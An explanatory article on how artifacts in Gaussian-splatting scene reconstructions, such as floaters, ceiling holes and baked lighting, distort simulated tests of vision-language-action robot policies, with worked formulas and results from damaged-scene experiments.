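# Robot policy failures caused by rendering and scene-reconstruction artifacts in simulated testing

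## How can a simulated test report a failure that exists only in the picture?

A rendering artifact is a feature of a computer-generated image that a real camera, at the same pose in the real scene, would not record. Artifacts matter in robotics because many robots now act on camera images, and engineers increasingly test these robots in simulated copies of real rooms, which software computes from video. A copy may have a blob hanging in the air above a table or a missing piece of wall, and a robot that works well in the real room can fail in the copy for that reason alone. The test records this failure the same way it would record a dropped cup or a missed grasp.

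### The policy, and why teams test it in simulation

The test evaluates a policy, a learned program that turns camera images, and often an instruction in words, into robot motions. Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which developers make by further training a large image-and-text model to output robot actions. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa et al., 2026) uses VLAs on two-armed robots with a wide-angle camera on each wrist. The policy receives the two wrist images and the robot's readings of its own joints (proprioception), and returns 32 small hand movements together with gripper openings. The robot carries out 8 or 16 of them, at ten a second, and then the policy receives fresh images and returns the next batch.

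The policy receives only camera images and joint readings, not the positions of objects. During a rollout (a complete attempt at a task, in simulation or on hardware), each image depends on where the last batch of movements left the cameras. One odd image can therefore lead to an odd movement, which moves the cameras to an even stranger viewpoint.

Rollouts on hardware are slow. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit a manipulation test to between 10 and 60 trials. *RoboDojo* (2026) standardised scene resets to save time and completed 180 physical trials in 202 minutes. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allowed each method it compared 3,200 rollouts to find conditions in which a VLA model fails. At *RoboDojo*'s pace, that would take about sixty hours of continuous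 robot time, and someone would have to move the lamp and camera between trials. Simulated rollouts start from exactly the same conditions every time, run in parallel and cause no wear.

Often a team only wants to know which of two policies to deploy, so the simulation needs to rank them in the same order as real trials do. This rank agreement can hold even when many single rollouts are wrong, as long as the errors hurt both policies about equally. A search for failures needs more than rank agreement, because engineers may act on each situation it reports.

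### The layers of a simulated scene

The bottom layer of a simulator is the physics engine, which tracks where the robot and the objects are and computes how they move when motors push and things touch. It works with collision shapes, which are simplified, invisible solids, and not with pictures. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), explains that simulators use these shapes (boxes, spheres, sets of convex pieces) because contact tests on detailed surfaces would be too slow. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, the tabletop is a flat plane.

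The parts that the camera records are layered over the collision shapes. The objects the robot handles are usually meshes (textured surfaces), which a generative model can produce from photographs. The room around them is a reconstructed scene, a simulated copy of a real place that software computes from photographs or video. The usual technique is 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), which represents a scene as many small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids that a computer can render quickly from any viewpoint. Software first works out where the camera was for each frame, then adjusts the ellipsoids until their rendering matches the frames.

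In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a close relative of 3DGS that represents scenes with flat disks instead of ellipsoids. They film a room for two to five minutes and typically have a working test scene in under an hour, with less than twenty minutes of human effort. The quality of the scene therefore depends on a few minutes of filming. A supported view is a camera pose close enough to the captured photographs for them to constrain the reconstruction. Away from supported views, the software has little information about how the scene looks.

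The last step is compositing. For each camera frame, Nishizawa and colleagues render the ellipsoids and the meshes separately, keep whichever surface is nearer at each pixel, and distort the result to match the real wide-angle lens. *DREAM* (2026) describes a method that represents the robot, objects and background as a single set of ellipsoids, which the renderer blends in order of depth. In both cases the policy receives one flat image that doesn't mark which layer each pixel came from.

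The picture and the physics can thus disagree. A floater, a blob that a faulty reconstruction leaves in empty space, generally has no collision shape, so the gripper passes straight through it. A table with a hole in its picture still holds up the cup. Nishizawa and colleagues deliberately damage only the background ellipsoids and leave the collision shapes, objects, starting positions and random seeds unchanged, so that any change in the results comes from the image. In *PolaRiS*, however, the software also extracts the room's collision surface from the reconstruction, so a bad reconstruction could make the contacts wrong as well as the image.

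### Scenario search

Scenario search is automated optimisation over scene settings (object positions, camera pose, light, colour) to find those in which a policy fails. Zhao and colleagues describe each scene with 25 numbers for the positions of the objects, camera and lamp and the colours of the table and its reflections. A program proposes a batch of scenes, runs the policy four times in each, and uses the failure rates to decide what to propose next. It gives no credit for a scene in which all four attempts fail, because the researchers want scenes that are hard but possible. One of their policies succeeded in 98 percent of attempts on the standard layouts and in 38 percent on a held-out set of the hard scenes the search found. Those scenes came from a hand-built benchmark, so holes and floaters from a bad scan played no part. In a reconstructed scene, the camera settings would also determine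 which parts of the reconstruction are visible, including the bad ones, and the failure rate that guides the search would not show whether those parts caused a failure.

### Artifacts, fragility and physics errors

A failure is artifact-driven if removing the artifact, and changing nothing else, prevents it. Genuine visual fragility is a policy's tendency to fail on images that a real camera could produce. A single rollout can involve both. For example, a policy that fails because of a dark smear that exists only in the reconstruction may also fail in front of a real one.

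Let *s* be the state of the world, *o* = *O*(*s*) the camera image in that state, *a* the action the policy returns given *o*, and *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*) the next state. An artifact is an error in *O*, whereas a physics error, such as wrong friction or mass, is an error in *f*. Aljalbout and colleagues define a perception gap and a dynamics gap along these lines, each as the average difference between the simulated and real versions of the function over situations that occur in the real world. This average can be small even when the image is badly wrong at one rarely visited camera pose, and a search that can reach that pose does not give it less weight for being rare.

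*SO-101 Bench* (2026) gives an example of a physics error. One policy put a single object into a bin in nine of nine attempts in simulation, but in only three of nine on the real robot. The paper attributes most of the poor real-world performance on bin tasks to the real plastic bin, which was far lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. This error hid a failure, but a physics error could just as easily create one, for example if the simulated cup were too slippery to hold.

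Jain and colleagues separated errors in the simulated robot's motion from errors in the rendered images by testing each on its own. In one test, the policy received real camera images, but the robot moved to the joint positions that the simulator had computed. Success did not drop. In the other, the policy received rendered images while the real robot carried out its actions, and the researchers copied the robot's actual joint positions back into the simulation. Success fell by about 25 percent across three tasks. This drop directly measures the real-to-sim gap, the difference between a policy's behaviour on real images and on rendered images of the same scene. The measurement covers only one policy and does not separate the effects of different image errors. Jain and colleagues suspect slight lighting differences and missing shadows between objects more than large defects such as holes.

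*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a check that takes less work. Replaying the same commands in simulation and on the robot reveals physics errors, and comparing the sensor data for matching states reveals errors in the picture.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a team wants a robot arm to put a cup into a box. Someone films the table and walls with a phone but never points it upward. The reconstruction looks excellent, and the team runs a scenario search over the cup's starting position. In one scenario the cup stands so close to the base of the arm that the arm has to fold up to lift it, which tilts the wrist camera toward the ceiling. The reconstruction has no ellipsoids there, so the renderer fills nearly half of the image with its default colour, black. The policy freezes, the time limit passes, and the search records a failure at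 the cup's coordinates. An engineer reading the results would wrongly conclude that the policy cannot handle cups near the base, when the missing ceiling caused the failure.

What would have to be true for this to matter on the real robot?

For a failure to exist only in the picture, the picture must be its cause. If the team fills the hole in the ceiling and the arm still freezes when they rerun the same scenario, something else is the cause, perhaps a joint limit. One rerun is not enough to tell, because many VLAs generate actions from random noise and can succeed or fail by chance in the same scene. Nishizawa and colleagues, who cut the same kind of hole in the ceilings of their scenes, ran each policy 80 times per condition with matching seeds.

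The real arm would also have to bring its camera to that pose. It probably would if the cup were in the same place and the policy behaved as it did in simulation before the hole appeared.

The hard condition to meet is that the real camera, in the same position, must deliver an image with the same effect on the policy. The real camera would see a white ceiling with strip lights, which looks nothing like a black hole. If the policy handles the white ceiling, the artifact caused the recorded failure and the advice about cups near the base is wrong. But real cameras do sometimes deliver black images. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how two families of VLA behave when the image blacks out or sticks on an old frame, and found that a blackout after the gripper has closed can make the robot drop more objects. How much a policy relies on the wrist view matters too. *Selective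 Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) blanked one camera at a time for a policy that had a wrist camera and a camera watching the scene. The policy still solved two thirds of the tasks without the scene camera, but almost none without the wrist camera. Blanking a whole camera is much harsher than a hole in part of the image, so neither result predicts the freeze in the simulated test. But both are reasons not to assume that a policy's reaction to black pixels matters only in the simulator.

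### Two costly mistakes

The team can now mistakenly spend robot time on a failure that is not real or dismiss a real one.

The first mistake uses up scarce hardware trials. Suppose the team tries the cup near the base twenty times on hardware and the robot succeeds every time. Those may be a third of all the trials the team can run, and the result is still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent. Some false alarms are normal in any simulated test. In drone research, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) reports that field tests reproduced four of six faults found in simulation. The other two resulted from differences between simulated and real geofence and failsafe behaviour, which are unrelated to images.

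A simulated test can also miss a genuine failure, which causes no immediate trouble and is harder to notice. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated driving, compares a fast, crude simulator with a slow, detailed one. Testers waste effort on failures that appear only in the crude simulator, and if they rely on it, they miss genuine failures that appear only in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues treat the second case as more serious, so their software runs the detailed simulator whenever it predicts that the two may disagree. However, their standard of truth is still a simulator, not real driving.

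Also in driving research, *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) labels a failure "valid" if it recurs across simulators and "invalid" if it depends on one of them. "Invalid" can be too strong, because the other simulators may have left out whatever triggers the failure.

*SO-101 Bench* gives some idea of how often each kind of disagreement occurs in manipulation. It paired simulated episodes with real ones. In 57 pairs the policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot, and in 10 it did the reverse, so this ordinary testing missed far more real failures than it falsely reported. Those proportions may not hold for a scenario search, which outputs only simulated failures. In the invented case, an engineer who spots the black hole will be tempted to delete the scenario, but it may be the only warning that the robot could fail if it later works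 under a dark warehouse roof.

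## What goes wrong in the images of a reconstructed scene, and why?

3DGS fits its ellipsoids only to photographs of the room, so a scene can match every photograph and still look wrong from a new viewpoint. Most defects arise this way. Others appear when the simulator adds objects or lamps that were not in the photographs.

### From ellipsoids to pixels

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023) introduced 3DGS in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*. They call each ellipsoid a Gaussian because its opacity fades from the centre outward along a bell curve. Each Gaussian has a position, a length along each of its three axes, a rotation, a peak opacity between 0 and 1, and a colour. The colour can change with the viewing direction, so a glossy table can look brighter from one side.

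To render an image, the computer projects each Gaussian onto the image plane, where it becomes a soft-edged ellipse. At a given pixel its opacity is

α = ω exp(−*d*²/2)

where ω is the peak opacity and *d* is the distance from the pixel to the centre of the ellipse, counted in standard deviations. One standard deviation out, 61 percent of the peak opacity remains, and two out, 14 percent.

The computer then sorts the Gaussians that cover the pixel from near to far and blends them, a step known as alpha compositing:

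*C* = *T*₁α₁*c*₁ + *T*₂α₂*c*₂ + … + *T*ₙαₙ*c*ₙ + *RB*

Here *c*ᵢ is the colour of the *i*-th Gaussian, and *T*ᵢ = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁) is the share of light that passes through the Gaussians in front of it. *R* is the share that passes through all the Gaussians, and *B* is a fixed background colour such as black.

A dark floater can make a pale surface look dark to the policy. Suppose the camera views a pale tabletop made of two Gaussians, one behind the other, each with opacity 0.9 and brightness 0.8 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Against a black background, the pixel's brightness is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.79. A floater in front with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.95 lets through only 5 percent of the table's light, so the pixel drops to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.79 = 0.23. The policy receives this dark pixel even though the table is still in the scene.

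| In front of the table | Share of the table's light that gets through | Pixel brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.79 |
| One floater, opacity 0.95 | 5% | 0.23 |
| One floater, opacity 0.1 | 90% | 0.73 |
| Ten floaters, opacity 0.1 each | 35% | 0.41 |

A single faint floater hardly matters, but ten along the same line of sight act like fog and reduce the contrast between the table and anything on it to about a third. *DOC-GS* (2026) describes this haze as common in scenes built from few photographs, where many low-opacity Gaussians fill space that should be empty.

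### What the fit leaves open

Before the fit starts, the software matches recognisable features between photographs. This gives it the camera positions and a sparse cloud of 3D points, and each point becomes a starting Gaussian. The computer then renders the scene from the position of one photograph, measures the difference between the two images, changes the Gaussians slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process, typically 30,000 times. Kerbl and colleagues measure the difference with a photometric loss:

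*L* = 0.8 *L*₁ + 0.2 *L*ₛ

*L*₁ is the average absolute difference between pixel values, and *L*ₛ shrinks as the two images agree better in brightness, contrast and structure. Every 100 steps, the software also adds and removes Gaussians. Where the gradients on existing Gaussians are still large, it copies the small ones and splits the large ones in two. It deletes any that have become almost transparent.

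This loss depends only on the photographs. A Gaussian that lies outside all of them can have any colour or shape without changing *L*, so the fit never corrects it. Usually there is no Gaussian there, so *R* equals 1 along the line of sight and the pixel takes the background colour, leaving a hole in the image. *Training end-to-end planners in sensor-level simulation*, a master's thesis on driving by Álvarez Guinarte (2026), describes black voids of this kind on passing cars that the recording vehicle had filmed only briefly and from one side. At the edge of the filmed region the image degrades more gradually, and Kerbl and colleagues show long, blotchy Gaussians in views that overlap little with the photographs.

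Even inside the filmed region, the photographs may not determine how far away a surface is. From one camera position, a small grey blob half a metre away can fill exactly the same pixels as a large grey patch on a wall two metres away. Moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways changes the direction to the blob by 11 degrees and the direction to the wall by 3, so a second photograph from there would distinguish them. Without a second photograph from a sufficiently different place, both fit the images equally well.

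Plain surfaces are harder still to reconstruct, because moving a white Gaussian across a white wall changes nothing in any photograph. The wall's Gaussians can sit in front of or behind the true surface, which makes it bulge. The fit can also compensate for a misplaced surface by adjusting its colour, which leaves the geometry wrong. A bulge in a tabletop shifts where things appear in the camera image. If the rendered table is 20 millimetres too high and the camera looks down at 45 degrees, a mark on the table appears 20 millimetres from its true place. Nishizawa and colleagues warp their tables on purpose with 30 smooth domes, each 10 to 30 millimetres high.

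### Why floaters survive the fit

Floaters start as Gaussians in the wrong place. *AD-GS* (2025) traces many of them to the step that adds Gaussians, which puts some in empty space when photographs are few. Kerbl and colleagues found that floaters tend to collect close to the cameras. Their method clears floaters by resetting all opacities to nearly zero every 3,000 steps, letting the fit raise them where needed, and deleting the Gaussians that stay nearly transparent. According to *AD-GS*, deletion often fails when photographs are sparse, because the fit recolours a floater to match the few images that contain it.

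*StableGS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) analyses how fitting can recolour a floater instead of removing it. In a simplified version of its set-up, a single blob of brightness *c* and opacity α hangs in front of an otherwise perfect scene. On a line of sight where the true brightness is *g*, the rendered brightness is α*c* + (1 − α)*g*, so the error is α|*c* − *g*|. Setting α to zero would remove both the error and the floater, but the fit can also reduce the error by moving *c* towards the brightness of whatever lies behind the blob. The pull on α is proportional to the sum of |*c* − *g*| over all lines of sight, so it weakens as *c* gets closer to the brightness behind the blob.

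Wang and colleagues conclude that the pull on both colour and opacity vanishes and the floater stays permanently. This is too strong for a single blob, where the pull on opacity vanishes completely only if the background has one uniform colour and is otherwise weak. A second effect slows the removal of opaque floaters. The software uses a sigmoid to keep opacity (α) between 0 and 1, which multiplies the pull by α(1 − α). This factor is about 25 times smaller at an opacity of 0.99 than at 0.5.

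Wang and colleagues also got more floaters when they halved the threshold for adding Gaussians. A more aggressive rule for adding Gaussians removed blur but introduced floaters in a variant of 3DGS that previously had none. A team that tunes a reconstruction for sharp detail may therefore create stray blobs in the air above the table.

These blobs are hard to notice from the places where the team filmed. *Low-Frequency First* (2025) reports that adding noise to the starting points of a clean reconstruction lowered image quality more at new camera positions than at those of the training photographs. This is because the fit can correct many of the errors visible from the training positions.

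### How much worse are new viewpoints?

Researchers usually test a reconstruction's quality by setting aside every eighth photograph in the sequence, fitting the scene to the rest, and comparing its renders with the photographs they set aside. Since people film along a smooth path, each test photograph has close neighbours on both sides. The test therefore measures interpolation between filmed views, but a robot's camera may go well beyond them.

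In *Mind the Gap*, Jia and Appia (2026) measured the difference by fitting two models to each scene, one in the usual way and one with a whole sector (a run of neighbouring viewing directions) withheld. Both models had the same number of training photographs and the same number of test photographs. The study used 16 scenes, ten from real photographs and six from AI-generated views, and three methods: the original 3DGS, Mip-Splatting and 3DGS-MCMC. With repeats and controls, it took 502 training runs.

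The images were scored by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared pixel error in decibels (dB). A drop of 3 dB doubles the squared error, and a drop of 10 dB multiplies it by ten. The withheld sector scored 3 to 12 dB worse in every scene and with every method. The average drop for the original 3DGS on real scenes was 5.8 dB, or nearly four times the squared error. The worst real scene was a kitchen counter, the one most like a manipulation task, where the score fell from 29.0 to 17.9 dB.

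The three methods differed far less from each other on the same scene, so better coverage would probably help a robotics team more than a better splatting method. Six changes to the fitting procedure barely helped, with the best recovering less than 0.2 dB.

Jia and Appia checked whether the withheld views were simply harder to render by comparing the models on 31 photographs that happened to fall into both test sets. The model trained without the whole sector still scored 5.8 dB lower. The gap also appeared in a neural radiance field (NeRF), an older type of reconstruction that stores the scene in a neural network instead of Gaussians. It was smaller there, at 3.7 dB on average, but largest in the same kitchen-counter scene.

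Test views were an average of 3.7 degrees from the nearest training photograph in the usual test and 15.2 degrees in the withheld sector. Within each scene, image quality fell as this angle grew. A robot's wrist can easily turn 15 degrees during a single grasp.

None of these scenes contained a robot, and indoors a sector of directions may not correspond to one connected part of the room, so the figures can't predict the error in a particular robot test. In driving, Álvarez Guinarte found the same tendency, with images getting worse the farther a simulated car moved sideways from the recorded path.

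### Wrong colours and frozen light

Jia and Appia also rendered their test views with the direction-dependent part of the colour switched off. About 62 percent of the gap remained, which they attribute mainly to misplaced Gaussians. The other 38 percent came from colours that fit the filmed directions but not new ones. They call the split approximate, since colour can compensate for bad geometry. In three of nine scenes, the new views were worse with direction-dependent colour than without it.

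A reconstruction can match every photograph and still show the wrong colour from other directions. Suppose a patch of wall has brightness 0.8 in every photograph, and all the photographs come from roughly one direction. A base brightness of 0.8 with no directional term fits them, but so does a base of 0.2 with a directional term that adds 0.6 on the filmed side and subtracts 0.6 on the opposite side, which makes the patch black from there. Kerbl and colleagues warn that the base colour can come out completely wrong if the photographs leave out a range of angles, for example when someone films the corner of a room or stands inside the room and films outward. People often film robot workspaces this way. To address the problem, Kerbl and colleagues fit the base colour alone for the first 1,000 steps and then add the directional terms gradually.

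Automatic exposure on the phone or camera causes further colour errors. It brightens some frames and darkens others, so the same tabletop varies in brightness between photographs. The fit may average these differences, model them as colour that changes with viewing direction, or add a thin dark floater in front of the cameras that took the dark frames. Nishizawa and colleagues switch on exposure compensation, which estimates a separate brightness correction for each photograph.

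The colour error can be large. In the ScanNet++ benchmark of indoor scenes, the original 3DGS scores 14.3 dB as rendered and 19.1 dB after a colour correction, which removes about two thirds of the squared error. A policy in a simulator receives the uncorrected image unless someone adds a correction.

Lighting causes a different problem. There is no lamp in the rendering formula. The colour of each Gaussian records how the surface looked under the lights that were on during filming, with shadows and reflections included. Graphics programmers call this baked lighting, and it has several visible consequences:

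- If the simulator moves its lamp, the meshes change and the room behind them does not. The cup may be lit from the left while the shadows on the wall still belong to a lamp on the right.
- A mesh cup casts no shadow on the splatted table unless the simulator adds one separately.
- If a real cup stood on the table during filming and someone deletes its Gaussians, its shadow stays behind as a dark stain.

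A robot reconstructed from Gaussians can keep the shading it had when it was filmed, even after it moves. Jain and colleagues film the robot separately, attach its Gaussians to the links of the arm, and move and rotate them with the joints. Their formula updates each Gaussian's position and shape but not its colour. The side of the forearm that faced the ceiling lamp during filming therefore stays bright when the arm rolls and that side faces the floor.

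Zhao and colleagues ran a scenario search that varied the light in a hand-built scene. A similar search in a splatted room would need special care because many of its lighting settings would produce images that no real camera could record.

### Seams and edges where layers meet

The texture of a mesh is a flat image wrapped around it, which software can make by projecting photographs onto the mesh. If neighbouring patches take their colours from photographs with different exposures, a visible line called a texture seam appears between them. Generated textures can also have seams, where the part a model copied from a photograph meets the part it invented. Jain and colleagues use a generative model called TRELLIS partly because it can fill in the sides of an object that the photographs don't show. An invented side can look plausible and still be an artifact, for example if it lacks a label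 that is on the back of the real box.

Errors can also appear where a mesh meets the splatted background. The simulator must determine which is nearer at each pixel, but a stack of half-transparent Gaussians has no single depth. A common choice is the average of their depths, weighted by how much each Gaussian contributes to the pixel. Suppose a floater with opacity 0.4 hangs 20 centimetres from the camera, a cup stands at 50 centimetres, and the table behind it is at 60. The average depth of the splat is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44 centimetres. Since this is less than the cup's depth, the simulator draws the background at that pixel instead of the cup.

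A warped table in the reconstruction can hide an object. A 20-millimetre bulge in its surface completely covers a pen about 10 millimetres thick.

Outlines look wrong even when the depths are right. At the edge of a cup, a real camera's pixels mix the colors of the cup and the table, but a simulator that picks one layer per pixel produces a hard, sometimes jagged border. The cup may also look much sharper than the slightly blurred room behind it.

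Fisheye images can have further joins. Nishizawa and colleagues render six square views around each wrist camera, like the faces of a cube, and warp them into the fisheye image. The usual projection of a Gaussian is approximate and gets less accurate towards the edge of a view, and the order in which Gaussians are blended depends on the direction the view faces. A large Gaussian that crosses between faces can therefore change slightly in shape or colour at the border.

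The order of blending also causes popping, a sudden change of colour as the camera moves. Suppose two Gaussians with opacity 0.6 overlap on a black background, one with brightness 0.9 and the other 0.2. The pixel has brightness 0.59 with the brighter one in front and 0.34 with the darker one in front, and a small turn of the camera can swap their order. Kerbl and colleagues saw occasional popping, mostly from large Gaussians on surfaces whose appearance changes with the viewing direction. According to *TIDI-GS* (2026), the usual image scores often miss floaters, wrong outlines and depth errors that show up when the camera moves.

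### Why wrist cameras are the most exposed

For a fixed camera, a simulator can skip the reconstruction and use green-screening, which pastes a real photograph of the room behind the simulated robot. Jain and colleagues point out that this fails for wrist cameras, because the background must change as the wrist moves. Wrist views must therefore be rendered from the reconstruction, and they are some of the hardest to render well.

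The person who scans a room usually holds the camera a metre or more from the table. The wrist camera works much closer, so floaters appear larger in its images. A blob 3 centimetres wide covers about 1 degree of the view from 1.5 metres away and 11 degrees from 15 centimetres, which makes its area in the image a hundred times larger. Nishizawa and colleagues place their artificial floaters 5 to 35 centimetres above the table, in space the grippers have to enter. Each floater is a cluster of four nearly opaque Gaussians with colours copied from nearby parts of the scene.

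A fisheye lens also takes in more of the room. A square view 90 degrees wide covers one sixth of all the directions around a camera, while a 200-degree fisheye lens covers 59 percent. The edges of the fisheye image show walls, shelves and perhaps the ceiling even when the gripper points straight at a cup. If the robot has two arms that move independently, the simulator has to render two of these images correctly at the same time.

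To capture more viewing directions, Nishizawa and colleagues film each scene for about four minutes with a 200-degree lens. They select between 150 and 219 frames and cut each into nine overlapping square views, one facing forward and eight tilted outward. This gives at least 1,350 images for fitting the reconstruction, covering far more directions than a phone video would. The images still don't show surfaces that stayed behind a monitor throughout the filming, or the tabletop from a height of 10 centimetres if the camera never went there.

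### When a floater becomes an obstacle

Some robots use the Gaussians to measure distances, so a floater can cause a failure that doesn't involve camera images. Marticorena, Fischer and Suenderhauf (2025) built *ReMoSPLAT*, a controller that moves an arm on a wheeled base to a given position and uses a splatted scene to avoid obstacles. The controller, which is a set of equations rather than a learned policy, treats the robot as 77 spheres and slows any sphere that gets close to the scene.

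They compared two ways to measure the distance. One finds the nearest point on the surface of any Gaussian and ignores its opacity. The other renders depth images from six virtual cameras at each sphere, which takes opacity into account. In a clean reconstruction of an office, made from 30 phone images with depth, the robot reached six of seven targets in simulation with either method. One target was placed behind a cupboard to test an unreachable position.

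To imitate a poor recording, Marticorena and colleagues then added 1,000 random points to the 50,000 starting points and fitted the scene again. The new reconstruction had ellipsoids floating in the air. The version that ignores opacity treated even nearly transparent floaters as solid, so it reported collisions that did not exist and reached none of the seven targets. The version with depth images reached four targets and never hit anything, but it sometimes got stuck in front of obstacles that were not there.

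The depth rule explains both the improvement and the remaining failures. Along each line of sight, it sets the depth at the last Gaussian that more than half of the light still reaches. One floater with opacity 0.1 lets 90 percent of the light through, so it doesn't change the depth. Seven in a row let only 48 percent through, so the rule places a surface in empty air. The experiment covers only one room, seven targets and one random set of points, so the exact counts mean little. But the drop from six to zero is too large to be chance, and the false collisions explain it.

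The collision surface that Jain and colleagues extract from a splat can contain the same kind of error. They render depth images of the splat, merge them into a 3D grid in which each cell stores its distance to the nearest surface, and draw a mesh where that distance crosses zero. The mesh can have a hole where the depth images contain no reading, so an object could fall through a table that looks intact. An opaque floater can become a solid lump in the mesh. If someone then removed the floater only from the camera image, the arm would bump into something invisible.

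## How much do these defects change what a policy does?

The most direct way to test whether an image defect changes what a policy does is to run the same policy in the same scene with and without the defect, as Nishizawa and colleagues did. Other researchers changed the rendering of a whole scene or rebuilt it from scratch, which covers more kinds of error but makes it harder to say what caused a difference.

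### Damaging a scene on purpose

The experiment uses three scenes. Duo and Flat use the same pair of Franka arms but have different tables and backgrounds, while TX-G2 has a different two-armed robot. In each scene, the robot has three tasks: move a cup, put tape into a box, and put a pen into a box. The experiment compares two candidate policies on each task, all of them versions of π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence.

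Three scenes with three tasks each give nine comparisons between two policies. In each comparison, each policy made 20 attempts on the real robot and 80 in simulation, for a total of 360 real rollouts and 1,440 simulated ones for every version of the scenes. A comparison counts as correct only if the policy that did better on the robot also did better in simulation, so a tie in simulation counts as wrong.

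The researchers then damaged the background in six ways and repeated the simulated rollouts with everything else unchanged. Two versions have a hole in the ceiling. The smaller is a cone that opens 54 degrees to each side of the vertical, which covers about a fifth of all directions from its tip. The larger removes everything above the tip except a protected zone around the table. Three versions have floaters above the table, at a different height in each, and the last has a warped table surface.

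Three more versions came from refitting the scenes with fewer images. One uses only the forward-facing view from each video frame and drops the eight tilted views. The other two also drop 30 percent of the frames, one as a continuous stretch and the other at random, leaving 134 of the 1,728 images in the Duo scene.

The table shows how many of the nine comparisons matched the real order, and how often a statistically significant difference between the two policies (Fisher's exact test, p < 0.05) appeared or disappeared relative to the clean scenes.

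| Version of the scenes | Same order as on the robot | Significant differences lost | Significant differences gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 of 9 | – | – |
| Ceiling hole, 54° | 7 of 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling hole, 90° | 7 of 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Low floaters | 7 of 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Middle floaters | 7 of 9 | 1 | 1 |
| High floaters | 7 of 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Warped table | 8 of 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Forward view only | 8 of 9 | 5 | 0 |
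| Forward view, one 30% stretch removed | 7 of 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Forward view, random 30% removed | 6 of 9 | 3 | 0 |

The damage had little effect on rankings. Holes and floaters each changed one comparison out of nine, both times the tape task in the TX-G2 scene. Randomly removing frames changed two, the tape and cup tasks in that scene.

The success counts behind the rankings changed much more. In the clean TX-G2 scene, the first tape policy succeeded in 15 of 80 rollouts and the second in 14. With the smaller ceiling hole, the first succeeded once and the second nine times. The ceiling is irrelevant to putting tape into a box, but the fisheye wrist cameras record it. The first policy's fall from 15 successes to 1 is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.0003), whereas the second's fall from 14 to 9 could easily be. With the hole, the second policy did significantly better than the first in simulation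 (p = 0.018), although it had done worse on the robot.

In the pen task in the Duo scene, the better policy succeeded 25 times out of 80 in the clean scene and 7 times with the larger hole, while the other policy went from 1 success to 4. The ranking stayed the same, so the comparison still counts as correct, even though the better policy lost more than two thirds of its successes. Both runs used the same 80 seeds, so anyone collecting that policy's 73 failures from the damaged scene would include at least 18 on seeds where it had succeeded without the hole. Because the policy generates its actions partly at random, any small change to the image might flip a few rollouts, but a net loss of 18 is too large for that to be the whole explanation (p < 0.001).

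Even in the clean scenes, a policy's simulated success rate differed from its real one by 31 percentage points on average. With 20 real and 80 simulated rollouts, chance alone would produce an average difference of at most about 10 points. Some of the remaining difference must come from physics. For example, the simulator attaches an object to the gripper as soon as both fingers touch it, which rules out most failures from slipping. Nishizawa and colleagues aim only to reproduce the policies' ranking, not their success rates.

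In the clean scenes, the simulated and real rankings disagreed in only one comparison, the cup task in the Flat scene. The two policies succeeded 8 and 7 times out of 20 on the robot, which is practically a tie, so the simulated ranking may still be correct. But the simulation overestimated the second policy's success rate, which was 74 percent in simulation and 35 percent on the robot.

### What nine comparisons can show

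With only nine comparisons, a simulator that picked winners at random would get at least eight right about 2 percent of the time, at least seven right 9 percent of the time, and at least six right 25 percent of the time. The clean result is therefore fair evidence that the simulated ranking is related to the real one, but six out of nine could easily be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for eight out of nine runs from 52 percent to nearly 100 percent, and even this is too narrow because the nine comparisons share three scenes, three tasks and one base model.

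The fall from eight to seven is even weaker evidence. It depends on a comparison that was 15 to 14 in the clean scene, which a new set of seeds might have reversed without any damage. Five damaged versions got this comparison wrong, but they all tested the same near-tie, so they aren't separate confirmations. The difference between removing random frames (6 of 9) and removing one continuous stretch (7 of 9) also comes down to a single comparison. Jia and Appia's results with withheld sectors would suggest the opposite order, and this experiment is too small to contradict them.

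The success counts are stronger evidence, because each compares 80 rollouts with 80 others that differ only in the image. They show that a defect in the background, far from any object the robot handles, can remove most of a policy's successes. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary scans, because the researchers chose the size and position of the damage, made the floaters nearly opaque, and tested only one arrangement of the warped table. All the policies came from one family and had only wrist cameras. A policy that also has a fixed camera might depend less on the ceiling. Nishizawa and colleagues also tried to use image-quality scores to predict which comparisons would go wrong, with little success.

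### Changing the whole picture

Jain and colleagues tested rankings on a larger scale with PolaRiS. They ran five VLAs in six real environments (600 rollouts) and in splatted copies of them (more than 93,000 rollouts). Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for steps such as reaching the object and lifting it.

Two measures compare simulated scores with real ones. Pearson correlation, *r*, equals 1 when a plot of simulated against real scores forms a rising straight line, even if the simulated scores are all far too low. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how serious the ordering mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real score difference between that policy and any other that the simulation puts in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 means that no pair is in the wrong order.

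The average correlation was 0.83 in the published paper and 0.9 in the earlier preprint. Both figures are for policies that were briefly trained further on simulated images. Without that training, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. On LIBERO, a hand-built benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90 and 95 percent, although their real performance ranged from poor to strong.

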